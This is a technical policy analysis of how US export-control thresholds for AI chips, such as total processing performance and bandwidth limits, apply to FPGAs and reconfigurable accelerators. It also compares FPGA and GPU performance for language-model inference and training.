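In practice, multiplier circuits could not fill the chip. Each one needs two 8-bit inputs, so 9,700 of them need about 155,000 bits on every clock cycle. Designs reduce this number by passing values from one multiplier to the next, but the wiring still runs out before the lookup tables do, and engineers often leave a quarter of the tables empty so that the software can find routes for all the signals.

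The clock is also slower, because each cycle must last long enough for a signal to travel the slowest path between two registers. Inside a hard multiplier, that path is short and the maker has tuned it. In the fabric, it passes through several tables and many wiring switches, and large designs typically run at 200 to 500 megahertz. Power is also a limit because a chip with every table switching at top speed would probably overheat.

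The estimates below compare a demanding but plausible design, which uses three quarters of the chip's lookup tables and runs at 400 megahertz, with a theoretical one that uses all of them and runs at 800 megahertz.

| Circuits built in the VC1902's fabric | Tables used | Clock | TPP added | Total with hard blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact 8-bit | 75% | 400 MHz | 46 | 1,233 |
| Exact 8-bit | 100% | 800 MHz | 124 | 1,311 |
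| Approximate 8-bit | 100% | 800 MHz | 235 | 1,422 |
| One-bit | 75% | 400 MHz | 270 | 1,457 |
| One-bit | 100% | 800 MHz | 720 | 1,907 |

With 8-bit numbers, the fabric adds between 4 and 20 percent, and the chip stays below 1,600. The one-bit rows apply to some experimental neural networks, whose numbers can only be +1 or −1. Multiplying two of these only requires checking whether they match, and the check and its share of the addition need about two lookup tables. An 8-bit operation counts for eight times as much as a one-bit operation in the TPP formula but needs more than forty times as many tables, so the fabric scores best on the shortest numbers.

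One-bit arithmetic would, at the theoretical limit, take the VC1902 past a processing performance of 1,600, and the chip would then fall under 3A090 if its die were smaller than about 600 square millimetres. Commerce could reply that the notes concern the bit lengths a chip is designed for, and AMD did not design this one for one-bit networks. That reply is awkward because FPGA makers advertise the ability to work at any bit length as a reason to buy their products.

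#### The datasheet figure

AMD rates the VC1902's AI Engines at 133 trillion 8-bit operations per second and has advertised the VCK5000, a card with the chip, at 145 trillion. The card's figure gives a TPP of 1,160, slightly less than the TPP counted from the hard blocks. Neither figure includes the fabric.

For the first Versal AI Edge chips, AMD did count the programmable logic, publishing a "total AI compute" that combines it with the engines and the multiplier blocks. The largest chip, the VE2802, has a total of 228 trillion 8-bit operations per second. The engines provide 202 trillion and the multiplier blocks about 9 trillion, which leaves 17 trillion for the programmable logic's 520,704 lookup tables. At the same rate per table, the VC1902's programmable logic would add a TPP of about 230, almost the same as the figure in the row for approximate multipliers at full use. AMD's marketing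 figure for programmable logic is thus close to a theoretical limit and several times what a customer would likely achieve.

Because the notes rely on the maker's highest claim, a maker can raise or lower a chip's legal TPP by choosing how much performance to claim for its fabric. The datasheet count is still the most practical of the three because it gives one number that an exporter and a customs officer can both look up. Commerce could remove most of the remaining doubt by stating in the notes that the TPP of a programmable logic device counts its hard blocks at their maximum rated clock and either excludes lookup tables or adds a set allowance for each one.

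Chipmakers already publish similar figures for other chips. AMD (2026) lists an older export measure, Adjusted Peak Performance, for each model of its EPYC server processors. An equivalent list of TPP figures for its FPGAs would at least show which counting method AMD uses.

#### What a laboratory could confirm

One US licensing rule already requires an independent check of TPP. The January rule (Federal Register, 2026) allows case-by-case review, instead of a presumption of denial, for licence applications to export some AI chips to China. The chips must have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and a US laboratory with no stake in the sale must confirm their specifications by testing samples.

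A laboratory can test a GPU by running a program that keeps all the multipliers busy. To test an FPGA, it first has to load a design, and the test measures only how fast that design runs. The laboratory can confirm the number and speed of the hard blocks, but no test can rule out a better design for the fabric. The Federal Register rule also calls for the applicant to report the chip's power consumption at maximum TPP, which for an FPGA depends on the design too. If an FPGA maker applied under this rule, the hard-block count would be the only count a laboratory could properly verify.

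### Chips that are mostly fabric

The VC1902 gets about nine tenths of its TPP from AI Engines, so uncertainty about the fabric has a limited effect on the total. The effect is much larger for the Virtex UltraScale+ VU19P, which has 35 billion transistors and about 4.1 million lookup tables but only 3,840 hard multipliers.

At 800 megahertz, which is slightly generous for this chip, the hard multipliers have a TPP of about 170. Filling the fabric with exact 8-bit circuits raises the total to about 730. Filling it with one-bit circuits instead raises the total to about 3,400, twenty times the figure for the hard multipliers alone.

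The performance density test only partly protects the VU19P from control. At the highest transistor density of its 16-nanometre process, about 29 million per square millimetre, the chip needs at least 1,200 square millimetres of silicon. A TPP of 3,400 then gives a performance density of at most 2.8, which could still be enough for 3A090.b. But AMD sells the VU19P mainly for emulating other chips, so the data-centre note would probably keep it outside 3A090 at that TPP.

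AMD's newer VP1902 has about 8.5 million lookup tables. The same extreme one-bit count gives its fabric a TPP of nearly 6,800, which would make it a 3A090.a chip in any market. The fabric would add only about 1,200 TPP with exact 8-bit multipliers, even if every table were in use.

The argument that TPP is undefined is strong for these chips. If TPP were calculated from the literal theoretical maximum, a tool for testing chip designs would rate as a more powerful AI chip than most FPGAs sold for AI, because of one-bit networks that almost nobody would run on it. Counting hard blocks avoids that result. Its weakness is that someone could in theory sell an AI accelerator made entirely of fabric, but at 8 bits such a chip would be slow, large and expensive for its TPP.

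### The TPP of current devices

The table below counts only hard blocks, at the makers' published maximum rates. Where a chip's multiplier blocks reach a higher TPP with longer numbers, the table uses the higher figure. The last column shows roughly how many chips it takes to reach a combined TPP of 12 million, the threshold in the November 2026 rule on data centres.

| Device | Bit length counted | Trillion operations per second | TPP | Chips for 12 million |
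|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 (GPU) | 8 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 760 |
| AMD Versal AI Core VC2802 | 8 (8-bit by 4-bit) | 405 | 3,240 | 3,700 |
| The same chip, 8-bit by 8-bit only | 8 | 202 | 1,616 | 7,400 |
| AMD Versal AI Edge Gen 2, 2VE3858 | 8 | 184 | 1,472 | 8,200 |
| AMD Versal AI Core VC1902 | 8 and 27 | 138 | 1,187 | 10,100 |
| Altera Stratix 10 NX 2100 | 8 | 143 | 1,144 | 10,500 |
| Altera Agilex 7 M-Series AGM 039 | 19 | 44 | 841 | 14,300 |
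| AMD Alveo V80 card | 27 | 25 | 674 | 17,800 |
| Achronix Speedster7t AC7t1500 | 8 | 61 | 491 | 24,400 |

No FPGA here has a TPP near 4,800, and most are so far below 1,600 that no reasonable allowance for their fabric would bring them up to that threshold. The Alveo V80, a data-centre accelerator card with 10,848 hard multipliers, has only about 4 percent of the H100's TPP. A mandate that starts at 3A090's thresholds would not cover it.

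The VC2802 is the exception. It has 304 AI Engines of a later type, each of which can multiply 256 pairs of 8-bit numbers per cycle, or 512 pairs made up of an 8-bit and a 4-bit number. The mixed mode is useful because many neural networks still work well when their weights are cut to 4 bits. TPP uses the bit length of the longer input, so mixed operations count as 8-bit and double the chip's TPP to 3,240.

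At that level, the VC2802 would need less than 2,025 square millimetres of logic to reach a density of 1.6. Ordinary lithography machines cannot print a single die larger than about 858 square millimetres, so the VC2802 easily reaches that density if it is one die. On a literal reading of the notes, it therefore belongs in 3A090 at least under paragraph b, provided AMD designs or markets it for data centres. With only the 8-bit by 8-bit mode, it would be borderline, and its classification would depend on its exact area. In either case, the classification depends only on the chip's engines, not its fabric.

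#### Numbers that share an exponent

The Stratix 10 NX raises a different problem with bit lengths. Besides 8-bit integers, its tensor blocks support formats in which a group of numbers shares one exponent, the part of a floating-point number that sets its scale. The chip runs one of these formats, Block FP16, at the same 143 trillion operations per second, and another, Block FP12, at 286 trillion.

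Taking the bit lengths from the format names gives a TPP of 2,288 for Block FP16 and 3,432 for Block FP12. The second figure would almost certainly put the chip in 3A090 if Altera marketed it for data centres. But the multipliers inside the tensor blocks receive only 8-bit numbers in the first format and 4-bit numbers in the second, because a separate circuit handles the shared exponent. Using those bit lengths gives both formats a TPP of 1,144, the same as for 8-bit integers.

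The notes define the bit length by the inputs to the multiplication, which supports the lower figure. But they don't mention shared exponents, and an official who started from the brochure could reasonably reach the higher figure.

AMD's Versal AI Edge Gen 2 chips have a similar format, MX9, which averages nine bits per number. If MX9 runs at the 8-bit rate and all nine bits count, the TPP of the 2VE3858 rises from 1,472 to 1,656. The increase is unlikely to matter because AMD sells the series for cars, cameras and other embedded equipment, and 3A090 excludes chips of this speed sold for those uses. GPUs increasingly use shared-exponent formats as well, so Commerce will probably need a rule for them whatever it decides about FPGAs.

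### Reconfigurable chips with countable units

Coarse-grained arrays do not have the counting problem that FPGA fabric has. SambaNova, a US company that makes AI accelerators for data centres, calls its chips reconfigurable dataflow units. Its SN40L has 1,040 compute units and 1,040 memory units, with switches that route data among them. For each neural network, the company's software sets what every unit does and where its results go, so data can pass through many steps of the network without returning to main memory.

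This reconfiguration changes how data moves through the chip but cannot add multipliers. SambaNova rates the SN40L at 638 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or about 0.6 trillion per compute unit. Multiplying 638 by the 16-bit operation length gives a total processing performance (TPP) of 10,208. A bad configuration may leave half the units idle, but the chip's peak performance stays the same. Its TPP is well above the 4,800 threshold in 3A090.a, so the SN40L belongs in that category as clearly as a GPU does. About 1,180 of these chips have a combined TPP of 12 million.

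The neural processor in AMD's Ryzen AI personal-computer chips works on a similar principle at a much smaller scale. The second generation performs about 50 trillion 8-bit operations per second, for a TPP of 400, which is far below the thresholds.

The AI Engines on a Versal chip are also a coarse-grained array, so the maker can count them in the same way. The claim that reconfigurable accelerators have no definite peak performance is therefore true, at most, of their programmable logic fabric, which SambaNova's chips do not have.

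### Adding up TPP across a data centre

The November 2026 rule also uses TPP to limit how much computing power a data centre can provide to Chinese customers without a licence. The law firm Wiley confirms that the limit is 12 million in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

That is about 760 H100s, 3,700 VC2802s or 17,800 Alveo V80s. An earlier quota supports the H100 conversion. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* equates a TPP of 790 million with roughly 50,000 high-end GPUs, or 15,800 each.

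Splitting the chips among several buildings would not necessarily avoid the threshold. Morrison Foerster explain that it also applies across linked data centres, meaning sites whose network connections let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single whole.

A data centre with only slower FPGAs does not need the licence, but it is less clear whether those FPGAs count towards the 12 million TPP threshold in a data centre that also has covered chips. Suppose an operator gives Chinese customers access to 600 H100s and 3,000 Stratix 10 NX chips. The GPUs have a combined TPP of 9.5 million and the FPGAs 3.4 million. If every chip counts, the total is 12.9 million and the operator needs a licence to receive more H100s for this use. If only covered chips count, it can receive about 150 more H100s before it needs one.

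The threshold refers to "significant compute", which could support the broader reading. The narrower reading fits the rule's purpose better, since the Bureau of Industry and Security presents the rule as a way to stop companies in countries of concern from training advanced models on advanced US chips. It is also much easier to apply. If uncovered chips counted, an operator would have to calculate a TPP for every server processor and every FPGA on a network card, and the FPGAs would raise the same problems of counting fabric.

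A drafter can avoid this with a few words. A provision on trusted companies in the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) refers to the combined TPP "of covered integrated circuits". Commerce could add the same words to its own rule, and it is accepting comments until January 19, 2027.

### Bandwidth limits in the AI OVERWATCH Act

Senator Jim Banks and five colleagues from both parties introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act on April 30, 2026. It would require a licence for any sale of a "covered integrated circuit" to a company in China or another country of concern. The Act would not require security features, but its definition of a covered chip matters for FPGAs because it adds a test that does not involve arithmetic.

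The U.S. Senate bill covers chips with the existing AI codes and chips that meet 3A090's main TPP and density thresholds. It also covers a chip with one or more digital processing units if it reaches any of these limits:

- 1,400 gigabytes per second of memory (DRAM) bandwidth
- 1,100 gigabytes per second of interconnect bandwidth
- 1,700 gigabytes per second for the two combined

Limits on memory bandwidth make sense for GPUs. A large language model must read many stored weights to produce each word of an answer, so memory speed can matter more than arithmetic. Nvidia designed its H20 for China with a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, which put it just outside 3A090, but its memory bandwidth of 4,000 gigabytes per second is high enough for a bandwidth test to catch it.

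FPGAs have high bandwidth for a different reason. They are used in radar and network equipment, which has to move many signals at once, so some have more than a hundred transceivers.

#### What counts as interconnect bandwidth

The U.S. Senate bill takes its definitions of TPP and performance density from 3A090 but doesn't define DRAM bandwidth or interconnect bandwidth. The January rule in the Federal Register defines both. DRAM bandwidth includes all the bandwidth between a chip and its DRAM, whether the memory is in the same package or elsewhere on the board. Interconnect bandwidth is the total over all the chip's inputs and outputs, in both directions, except for links to other chips in the same package. Memory reached through an interconnect counts only once.

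Those definitions apply to licence applications under that rule, and the bill doesn't refer to them. Commerce would probably use them anyway. It has counted both directions before, in the 2022 version of 3A090, which applied only to chips with at least 600 gigabytes per second of input and output, measured the same way. A company could still argue that "interconnect" in the bill means links to other AI chips, or that only one direction counts.

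The choice makes a large difference for FPGAs. The figures below are in gigabytes per second and come from the manufacturers' published memory and transceiver speeds.

| Chip | Memory bandwidth | Input and output, one direction | Input and output, both directions | Memory plus both directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 3,350 | 514 | 1,028 | 4,378 |
| AMD Versal Premium, largest | 100 | 1,125 | 2,250 | 2,350 |
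| AMD Versal HBM, largest | 820 | 700 | 1,400 | 2,220 |
| Achronix Speedster7t AC7t1500 | 512 | 544 | 1,088 | 1,600 |
| AMD Virtex UltraScale+ VU13P | 77 | 524 | 1,048 | 1,125 |

The largest Versal Premium chip has a TPP of only about 890 but more than twice the H100's interconnect bandwidth. That bandwidth far exceeds the interconnect limit of 1,100 if both directions count, and barely exceeds it if only one does. The Versal HBM chip exceeds both the interconnect limit and the combined limit if both directions count, and neither if only one does.

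The Achronix chip and the VU13P fall just short of the limit. But the January definition covers all of a chip's inputs and outputs, and the VU13P also has 832 ordinary pins. Running them in pairs, at one gigabit per second per pair, would add 52 gigabytes per second and bring the chip to the limit. The owner decides whether the pins carry data and whether they connect to memory or something else, so counting input and output raises the same doubts as counting arithmetic in the fabric.

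Altera's Agilex 7 M-Series is similar. Its stacked and external memory together provide up to about 1,100 gigabytes per second, which is below the memory limit. It would reach the combined limit with another 600 gigabytes per second of input and output, which takes 42 transceivers running at 58 gigabits per second in each direction.

#### Chips and the cards that carry them

A card often uses only part of its chip's bandwidth. The Alveo V80 uses a chip from the Versal HBM family, but the card's four network ports and its connection to the server provide about 330 gigabytes per second, counting both directions. Adding memory bandwidth brings the total to less than 1,200 gigabytes per second, well below the combined limit.

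The bill applies the limits to the chip and then covers any product that contains a covered chip. If the chip's unused transceivers count, the V80 is covered because of bandwidth that its buyer cannot use without removing the chip from the card. The January definition suggests that they do count, since it refers to all of the integrated circuit's inputs and outputs.

#### Whether the bill would cover FPGAs for moving data

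Read literally, the bill would cover several large FPGAs that are slow at AI, provided their makers design or market them for data centres. It excludes other FPGAs, so chips sold only for radar or base stations would not be covered. Unlike the Chip Security Act text, the bill has no exclusion for network switches, so an FPGA would not be exempt because it moves data inside a data centre.

However, an FPGA maker could revive the argument that empty fabric is not a "digital processing unit", because the bill does not repeat the note in 3A090 that names FPGAs. The argument would not work for Versal chips, which have Arm processors among their hard blocks. It might work for an older FPGA such as the VU13P, which has no Arm processors, though Commerce could reply that the chip's 12,288 hard multipliers are processing units too.

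Adding a minimum TPP to the bandwidth limits would solve most of the problem. A floor of 1,600, for example, would still cover the H20, while the Versal Premium and Versal HBM chips would fall well below it. Congress would be wise to add one before passing the bill, because Commerce could not change the technical limits until two years after sending Congress a national AI strategy, which the bill also requires.

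The consequences would be milder than for a fast AI chip, because bandwidth alone does not put a chip in the bill's stricter class of "restricted" chips, for which Commerce would have to refuse every licence to a country of concern. A chip is restricted if it reaches a TPP of 21,000, or a TPP of 1,600 with a density of 21. For chips first marketed after January 1, 2026, reaching the ordinary 3A090 levels is enough. FPGAs can stay in production for decades, so an older model such as the VC2802 could remain eligible for a licence for many years while Commerce had to refuse one for a new FPGA of the same speed.

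## AI inference on FPGAs

Most FPGAs are too slow at arithmetic to meet the 3A090 thresholds, but arithmetic speed alone doesn't determine how much AI work they can do. Running a large language model for a single user takes far less arithmetic than training one, and the speed depends mainly on how fast the chip can read its memory. FPGAs with stacked memory are much closer to GPUs in memory speed than in arithmetic speed.

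### Why memory limits text generation

A language model handles a request in two stages. In the first, called prefill, it processes the user's prompt. The prompt's tokens (words or parts of words) are all available at the start, so the chip can read each of the model's weights from memory once and use it for every token. In the second, called decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time. Each token depends on the one before, so for a single user the chip has to read all the weights again for every new token.

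During decode, each weight takes part in only one multiplication and one addition per token, as *LazyWeights* (2026) points out, and a modern chip can do this much faster than it can fetch the weight. In an example from *Who Needs DRAM?* (2026), a model with 70 billion 16-bit weights has to read 140 gigabytes to produce one token. The speed for one user therefore has a simple upper bound:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token.

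A model with 8 billion parameters stored at 4 bits each takes up 4 gigabytes. The makers' published bandwidths give these bounds for it:

| Chip or card | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Upper bound (tokens per second) |
|---|---|---|
| AMD Alveo U55C (FPGA) | 460 | 115 |
| AMD Alveo V80 (FPGA) | 819 | 205 |
| Nvidia A100 (GPU, 2020) | 2,039 | 510 |
| Nvidia H100 (GPU, 2022) | 3,350 | 838 |
| Nvidia B200 (GPU, 2024) | 8,000 | 2,000 |

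The V80 has about 4 percent of the H100's TPP but 24 percent of its memory bandwidth. For inference limited by memory bandwidth, TPP therefore understates the V80's performance relative to the H100 by a factor of about six.

The chip must also read the key-value cache, which holds intermediate results for all earlier tokens so that the model need not recompute them. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) reports that the cache of Llama 3 8B takes up 0.54 gigabytes after 4,000 tokens and 17 gigabytes after 128,000. The smaller cache lowers the V80's bound from 205 to 181 tokens per second, and the larger one would lower it to about 39.

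Fast GPUs often fall well short of their bound. Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, measured a 7-billion-parameter model with 16-bit weights on four Nvidia GPUs, serving one request at a time. The small L4 reached 81 percent of its bound, but the H100 reached only 27 percent. This is partly because the server's main processor must launch each small step of the calculation on the GPU, and the delay matters more when the memory is fast. Recording the steps once and replaying them made the H100 1.26 times as fast. An FPGA can avoid much of this delay because its circuits pass data directly from one step to the next.

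### When arithmetic becomes the limit

A chip that processes several requests together can read each weight once and use it for all of them. The number of requests processed together is the batch size. As the batch grows, the chip does more arithmetic but reads the same amount of weight data, so at some batch size the multipliers become the bottleneck.

The V80 reaches that point early. *LUT-LLM* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) puts the V80's peak at 25 trillion 8-bit operations per second at 250 megahertz, the clock speed the paper's design achieved. An 8-billion-parameter model needs 16 billion operations per token, so the V80 cannot exceed about 1,560 tokens per second for all users combined, compared with about 124,000 for the H100. The bounds below are for the same 4-bit model and exclude the key-value cache.

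| Batch size | V80, tokens per second | H100, tokens per second | H100's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 205 | 838 | 4 times |
| 8 | 1,560 | 6,700 | 4 times |
| 64 | 1,560 | 53,600 | 34 times |
| 256 | 1,560 | 124,000 | 79 times |

The V80's rated maximum clock would allow about 75 trillion operations per second and cut the largest gap to 26 times, but large designs rarely run close to that speed. GPUs also become limited by arithmetic, but at larger batch sizes. *PAPI* (2025) modelled an A100 running a 30-billion-parameter model and checking eight guessed tokens per request at once. Memory was the limit at batch sizes of 4 to 16, and arithmetic became the limit at batch sizes above 32 for the layers that hold most of the weights.

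But each conversation needs its own key-value cache, so the memory traffic for caches grows with the batch. With 4,000-token conversations and a 16-bit cache, the H100 runs out of memory at about 140 conversations and produces at most 5,900 tokens per second, far below its arithmetic limit. The V80 runs out at about 52 conversations and produces at most 1,330 tokens per second. The GPU's advantage in decode is then again close to four times.

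Prefill speed still depends on arithmetic throughput. A 3,600-token prompt takes at least 2.3 seconds on the V80 at 250 megahertz and 0.03 seconds on the H100. The user therefore waits longer for an FPGA to start answering, although it can then generate the answer at a respectable speed.

### FPGA experiments and their GPU baselines

Most papers on FPGA designs for language models report that the design beats a GPU in speed or energy efficiency. The size of the advantage depends heavily on which GPU the researchers chose and how well they set it up.

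DFX, an early example from 2022, ran the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 across four Alveo U280 cards in 16-bit arithmetic and generated roughly 120 tokens per second. *A Survey on Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2024) credits it with 3.8 times the throughput and 4 times the energy efficiency of a GPU system. That system used Nvidia V100s, a 2017 design that the A100 had already replaced.

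*FlightLLM* (2024) ran a more useful model, Llama 2 7B, on one U280. Its software removes many of the model's weights and compresses the rest to about 3.5 bits each, then produces instructions for a processor built in the FPGA. At batch size 1, it had 6 times the energy efficiency of a V100S. Patel and Singh also report 1.2 times the throughput of an A100 for a version on a newer Versal board. But *HyCoInfer* (2026) reports that the U280 version took nearly 30 times as long as an A100 to produce its first token.

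GPU software then improved. A study by He and colleagues found that an A100 running Llama 2 7B with better attention software and compressed weights was 2 to 6.4 times as fast as leading FPGA designs, including FlightLLM, with similar or better energy efficiency. The earlier FPGA advantage had therefore come largely from comparing FPGAs with an A100 running untuned software.

#### Replacing multiplication with lookup

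Their own design, LUT-LLM, is meant to regain the advantage by doing less arithmetic. It splits the numbers flowing through the model into pairs and replaces each pair with the nearest of 64 stored pairs, then does the same for the weights with 16 stored pairs. The chip can then look up the result for any combination in a table of 1,024 precomputed answers. For example, if the input is (6, 3) and the nearest stored pair is (6, 2), multiplying by the weights (1, 3) gives 12 instead of the exact 15. Training adjusts the model to tolerate such errors.

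On a V80, LUT-LLM ran the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen 3 for one user. It generated text 1.10 times as fast as an A100 running a 4-bit version in vLLM, a widely used serving program, and was at least three times as energy-efficient. The 4-bit vLLM setup is a good software baseline, but the A100 was already a five-year-old GPU. The FPGA version scored 30.8 on a difficult question-answering test, against 33.1 for the uncompressed model. The V80 would probably lose its speed advantage on larger models, which use a GPU's bandwidth better. The LUT-LLM paper estimates that the V80 would run a 32-billion-parameter model at only 0.8 times the speed of the 4-bit A100.

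LUT-LLM also exposes a weakness in TPP as a measure. TPP counts only multiply-accumulate operations, so it misses the memory lookups that replace three quarters of the usual arithmetic operations in this design.

#### Results from 2026

*FlexLLM* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that a U280 FPGA running Llama 3.2 1B mostly in 4-bit arithmetic decodes 1.64 times as fast as an A100 GPU, but the main comparison is uneven because the A100 runs the model in 16 bits. The compressed model is also noticeably worse at predicting text, with a perplexity of 12.68 against 8.94 (lower is better). The paper projects a 6.55-fold gain for a V80 FPGA, but the design was not run on one. Against an A100 using 4-bit weights in vLLM, the V80 is projected to outperform only when the answers are long, and the A100 does best with long prompts and short answers.

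*Cruella* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by employees of the South Korean chip company HyperAccel, makes the most careful comparison. It tested the FPGA and GPU with the same mixture of 4-bit and 16-bit weights, one request at a time, and used GPU software tuned for the job. Llama 3.1 8B generated 36.8 tokens per second on an Alveo U55C FPGA. Across the models tested, an Nvidia A40 GPU was on average 2.7 times as fast with short contexts. The A40 usually used more energy per token, 1.75 times as much on average. The A40 dates from 2020 and has about a fifth of an H100's memory bandwidth, so even a well-designed FPGA was slower than an old, mid-range GPU.

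Only one of these comparisons uses a recent GPU. In *SymbolicLight V2* (2026), an FPGA generates 643 tokens per second against 407 for an RTX 5090 and uses 89 percent less energy. However, the model is custom and suits unusual hardware, and the FPGA uses integer arithmetic while the GPU uses 32-bit floating point. *ELiTeFormer* (2026) reports 5.6 times the tokens per joule of an A100, using the VC1902 chip on AMD's VCK5000 card, but some of the gain comes from the model, because the FPGA runs a new 1-billion-parameter model while the GPU runs Llama 3. At long contexts, the FPGA was 1.3 times as fast as an optimised GPU version of another highly compressed model.

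Measured speeds fit the bandwidth calculation better than they fit any general claim that FPGAs beat GPUs. The table includes *SwiftKV* (2026), which reports one of the highest speeds for a 7-billion-parameter model on a single FPGA. All the figures are for one request at a time, and the calculated bounds ignore the key-value cache.

| Work and chip | Model and weights | Upper bound (tokens per second) | Measured | Share of bound |
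|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlightLLM, Alveo U280 | Llama 2 7B, about 3.5-bit | 156 | 55 | 35% |
| SwiftKV, Alveo U55C | Llama 2 7B, 4-bit | 137 | 81.5 | 60% |
| Zhang and colleagues, Alveo U280 | Llama 3.2 1B, 4-bit | 740 | 144 | 19% |
| Yang and colleagues, Alveo U55C | Llama 3.1 8B, 4-bit and 16-bit | 68 | 36.8 | 54% |
| Chen, Nvidia H100 | Qwen 2.5 7B, 16-bit | 250 | 67 | 27% |

An FPGA with 460 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth appears to beat the H100 because the H100 row uses plain software and weights four times as large as SwiftKV's. Compressing weights also helps GPUs if the software is good. On Chen's L4 GPU, one 4-bit program cut the time per token from 62 to 45 milliseconds, and another cut it to 17.

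#### Long texts and mixed systems

Researchers disagree about how text length affects the comparison between FPGAs and GPUs. Forcha and colleagues cite one study in which the FPGA advantage narrows as sequences lengthen, and they could not reconcile it with FlightLLM's advantage over the A100. The conflict may arise partly because "length" can refer to either the output or the context. A longer output increases the share of time spent on decode, where FPGAs do well, as in FlexLLM. In tests by Yang and colleagues, however, the A40's lead grew from 2.7 to 4.2 times as contexts lengthened to 16,000 tokens, because a longer context enlarges the key-value cache and their FPGA design reads the same cache several times for each token.

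A system with both GPUs and FPGAs can assign each chip the inference stage it handles best. *HyCoInfer* proposes using GPUs for prefill and FPGAs for decode, and *Understand and Accelerate Memory Processing Pipeline for Large Language Model Inference* (2026) reports a 1.8-fold speedup over GPUs alone from this division. This is probably the best use of FPGAs for someone with few GPUs, since it avoids the FPGAs' slow prefill and frees the GPUs for arithmetic-heavy work.

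### FPGAs in commercial AI services

Microsoft's Brainwave, the best-known FPGA inference service, used Intel Stratix 10 chips to process Bing and Azure requests as they arrived instead of in batches. It avoided the memory limit by keeping a network's weights inside the FPGAs and dividing large networks among several of them. That worked for the smaller networks of the late 2010s. A fairly small language model today, with 8 billion parameters at 4 bits each, is nearly 50 times the size of a V80's on-chip memory, so the same method would take dozens of cards.

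Positron, a US start-up, sells Atlas, an FPGA server for language models. It contains eight cards with Altera's Agilex 7 M-Series chips, according to Jon Peddie Research's *Positron jumps up to the big league investment circle*. eeNews Europe's *Positron raises $23.5m for FPGA-based sustainable AI* reports that the company was already shipping Atlas to data centres and to neoclouds, smaller cloud companies specialising in AI hardware rental. Eight of these FPGAs have a combined TPP of about 6,700, less than half that of one H100.

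Positron's performance figures are self-reported. In a comparison covered in Tom's Hardware's *Positron AI says its Atlas accelerator beats Nvidia H200 on inference*, Atlas gives each user 280 tokens per second from Llama 3.1 8B in 16-bit arithmetic and draws 2,000 watts, while Nvidia's eight-GPU DGX H200 gives 180 and draws 5,900. The Atlas figure is plausible, since it requires about half of the eight FPGAs' memory bandwidth, but the Nvidia figure requires only about 8 percent of the GPUs' bandwidth. A model this small fits on one GPU, and spreading it across eight adds a lot of communication between them, so an operator would normally run eight separate copies, one per GPU, and serve many more users.

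Positron's *Software & Systems Overview* reports a test that is fairer in one respect, because its 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model does need several chips. At batch size 8, the company reports 151.9 tokens per second per user for Atlas and 46.8 for a DGX H100. It lists their prices as $175,000 and $309,000. Those figures imply that Atlas delivers 5.7 times the performance per dollar, although the company advertises 6.5. The page does not give the precision. With 16-bit weights, Atlas would have to read more than 21,000 gigabytes per second, but its FPGAs can read at most about 8,800. It must therefore have used weights of less than 7 bits or produced several tokens per pass. If the DGX had 16-bit weights, it used only a quarter of its memory bandwidth.

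*Powerful AI Inference* is a demonstration by BittWare, which makes Positron's cards. Its baseline is also weak, because the two H100s produce only about 140 tokens per second running Llama 3.1 8B, a third of what their memory bandwidth allows at 16 bits.

Another start-up, ElastixAI, runs language models on ordinary FPGA servers. The company argues in DGT Industrial's *ElastixAI Emerges From Stealth With FPGA Approach to Gen AI Supercomputing* that buyers should look at the cost of memory bandwidth and capacity, and that GPUs without built-in 4-bit arithmetic waste most of the benefit of 4-bit weights. Chen's results support the second claim for some GPU software, but not for the best GPU software.

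Positron has since raised $230 million to move from FPGAs to Asimov, a fixed chip of its own design. Jon Peddie Research says Positron still plans to launch each generation on FPGAs first. FPGAs let the company sell a product before it could afford to manufacture a chip. Once it has enough customers, a fixed chip should do the same job more cheaply and efficiently.

### Why few people train models on FPGAs

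Training processes many long texts at once, so the chip uses each weight it reads for thousands of tokens, and arithmetic speed is usually the limit. Patel and Singh estimate that training Llama 3 8B took about 7.2 × 10²³ operations. One H100 running constantly at its 16-bit peak would need 23 years to do that many. He et al. put the V80's 16-bit peak at 5.3 trillion operations per second, so one card would need about 4,300 years.

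Memory is also a problem for training on FPGAs. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025) notes that training must store intermediate results and gradients, which show how to adjust each weight, and must support a wide range of operations in both directions through the network. A common training method needs about 16 bytes per parameter for the weights, gradients and related values, so an 8-billion-parameter model would fill four 32-gigabyte V80s before storing any intermediate results. Engineers also change training methods often, and each change could require redesigning the FPGA's circuits.

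Published training experiments are therefore small and mostly aim to save energy. *LocalTrain* (2026) trained networks to recognise tiny images on a low-cost AMD KV260 board. The board used about 40 percent less energy than an Nvidia Jetson, a small computer for robots and other devices, but took about 1.8 times as long. *Ultra Memory-Efficient On-FPGA Training of Transformers via Tensor-Compressed Optimization* (2025) trained a small, heavily compressed language model. The FPGA was slower than an RTX 3090 gaming card and used about 1.3 times less energy, according to design-tool estimates. These methods could be useful for adapting a model on a device in the field, but they do not make it possible to train a frontier model.

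### Matching 1,000 H100s

The same figures give a rough idea of the FPGA fleet that could replace a cluster of 1,000 H100s. The cluster would cost about $39 million at the server price Positron quotes, and its GPUs would draw 0.7 megawatts. AMD's V80 FPGA card launched at $9,495 and draws up to 190 watts.

The estimate for a busy chat service assumes the 8-billion-parameter model, 3,600-token prompts and 500-token answers. At the limits calculated above, a V80 takes 2.3 seconds for each prompt and 0.4 seconds for its share of each answer, while an H100 takes 0.03 and 0.08 seconds. Matching one H100 would therefore take 24 V80s, or 10 if they ran at their maximum clock speed. The lower training estimate similarly assumes four times the clock speed of LUT-LLM.

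| Job of the 1,000 H100s | V80s needed | Price of the cards | Power of the cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode limited by memory bandwidth | 4,100 | $39 million | 0.8 MW |
| Busy chat service, both stages | 10,000–24,000 | $95–228 million | 1.9–4.6 MW |
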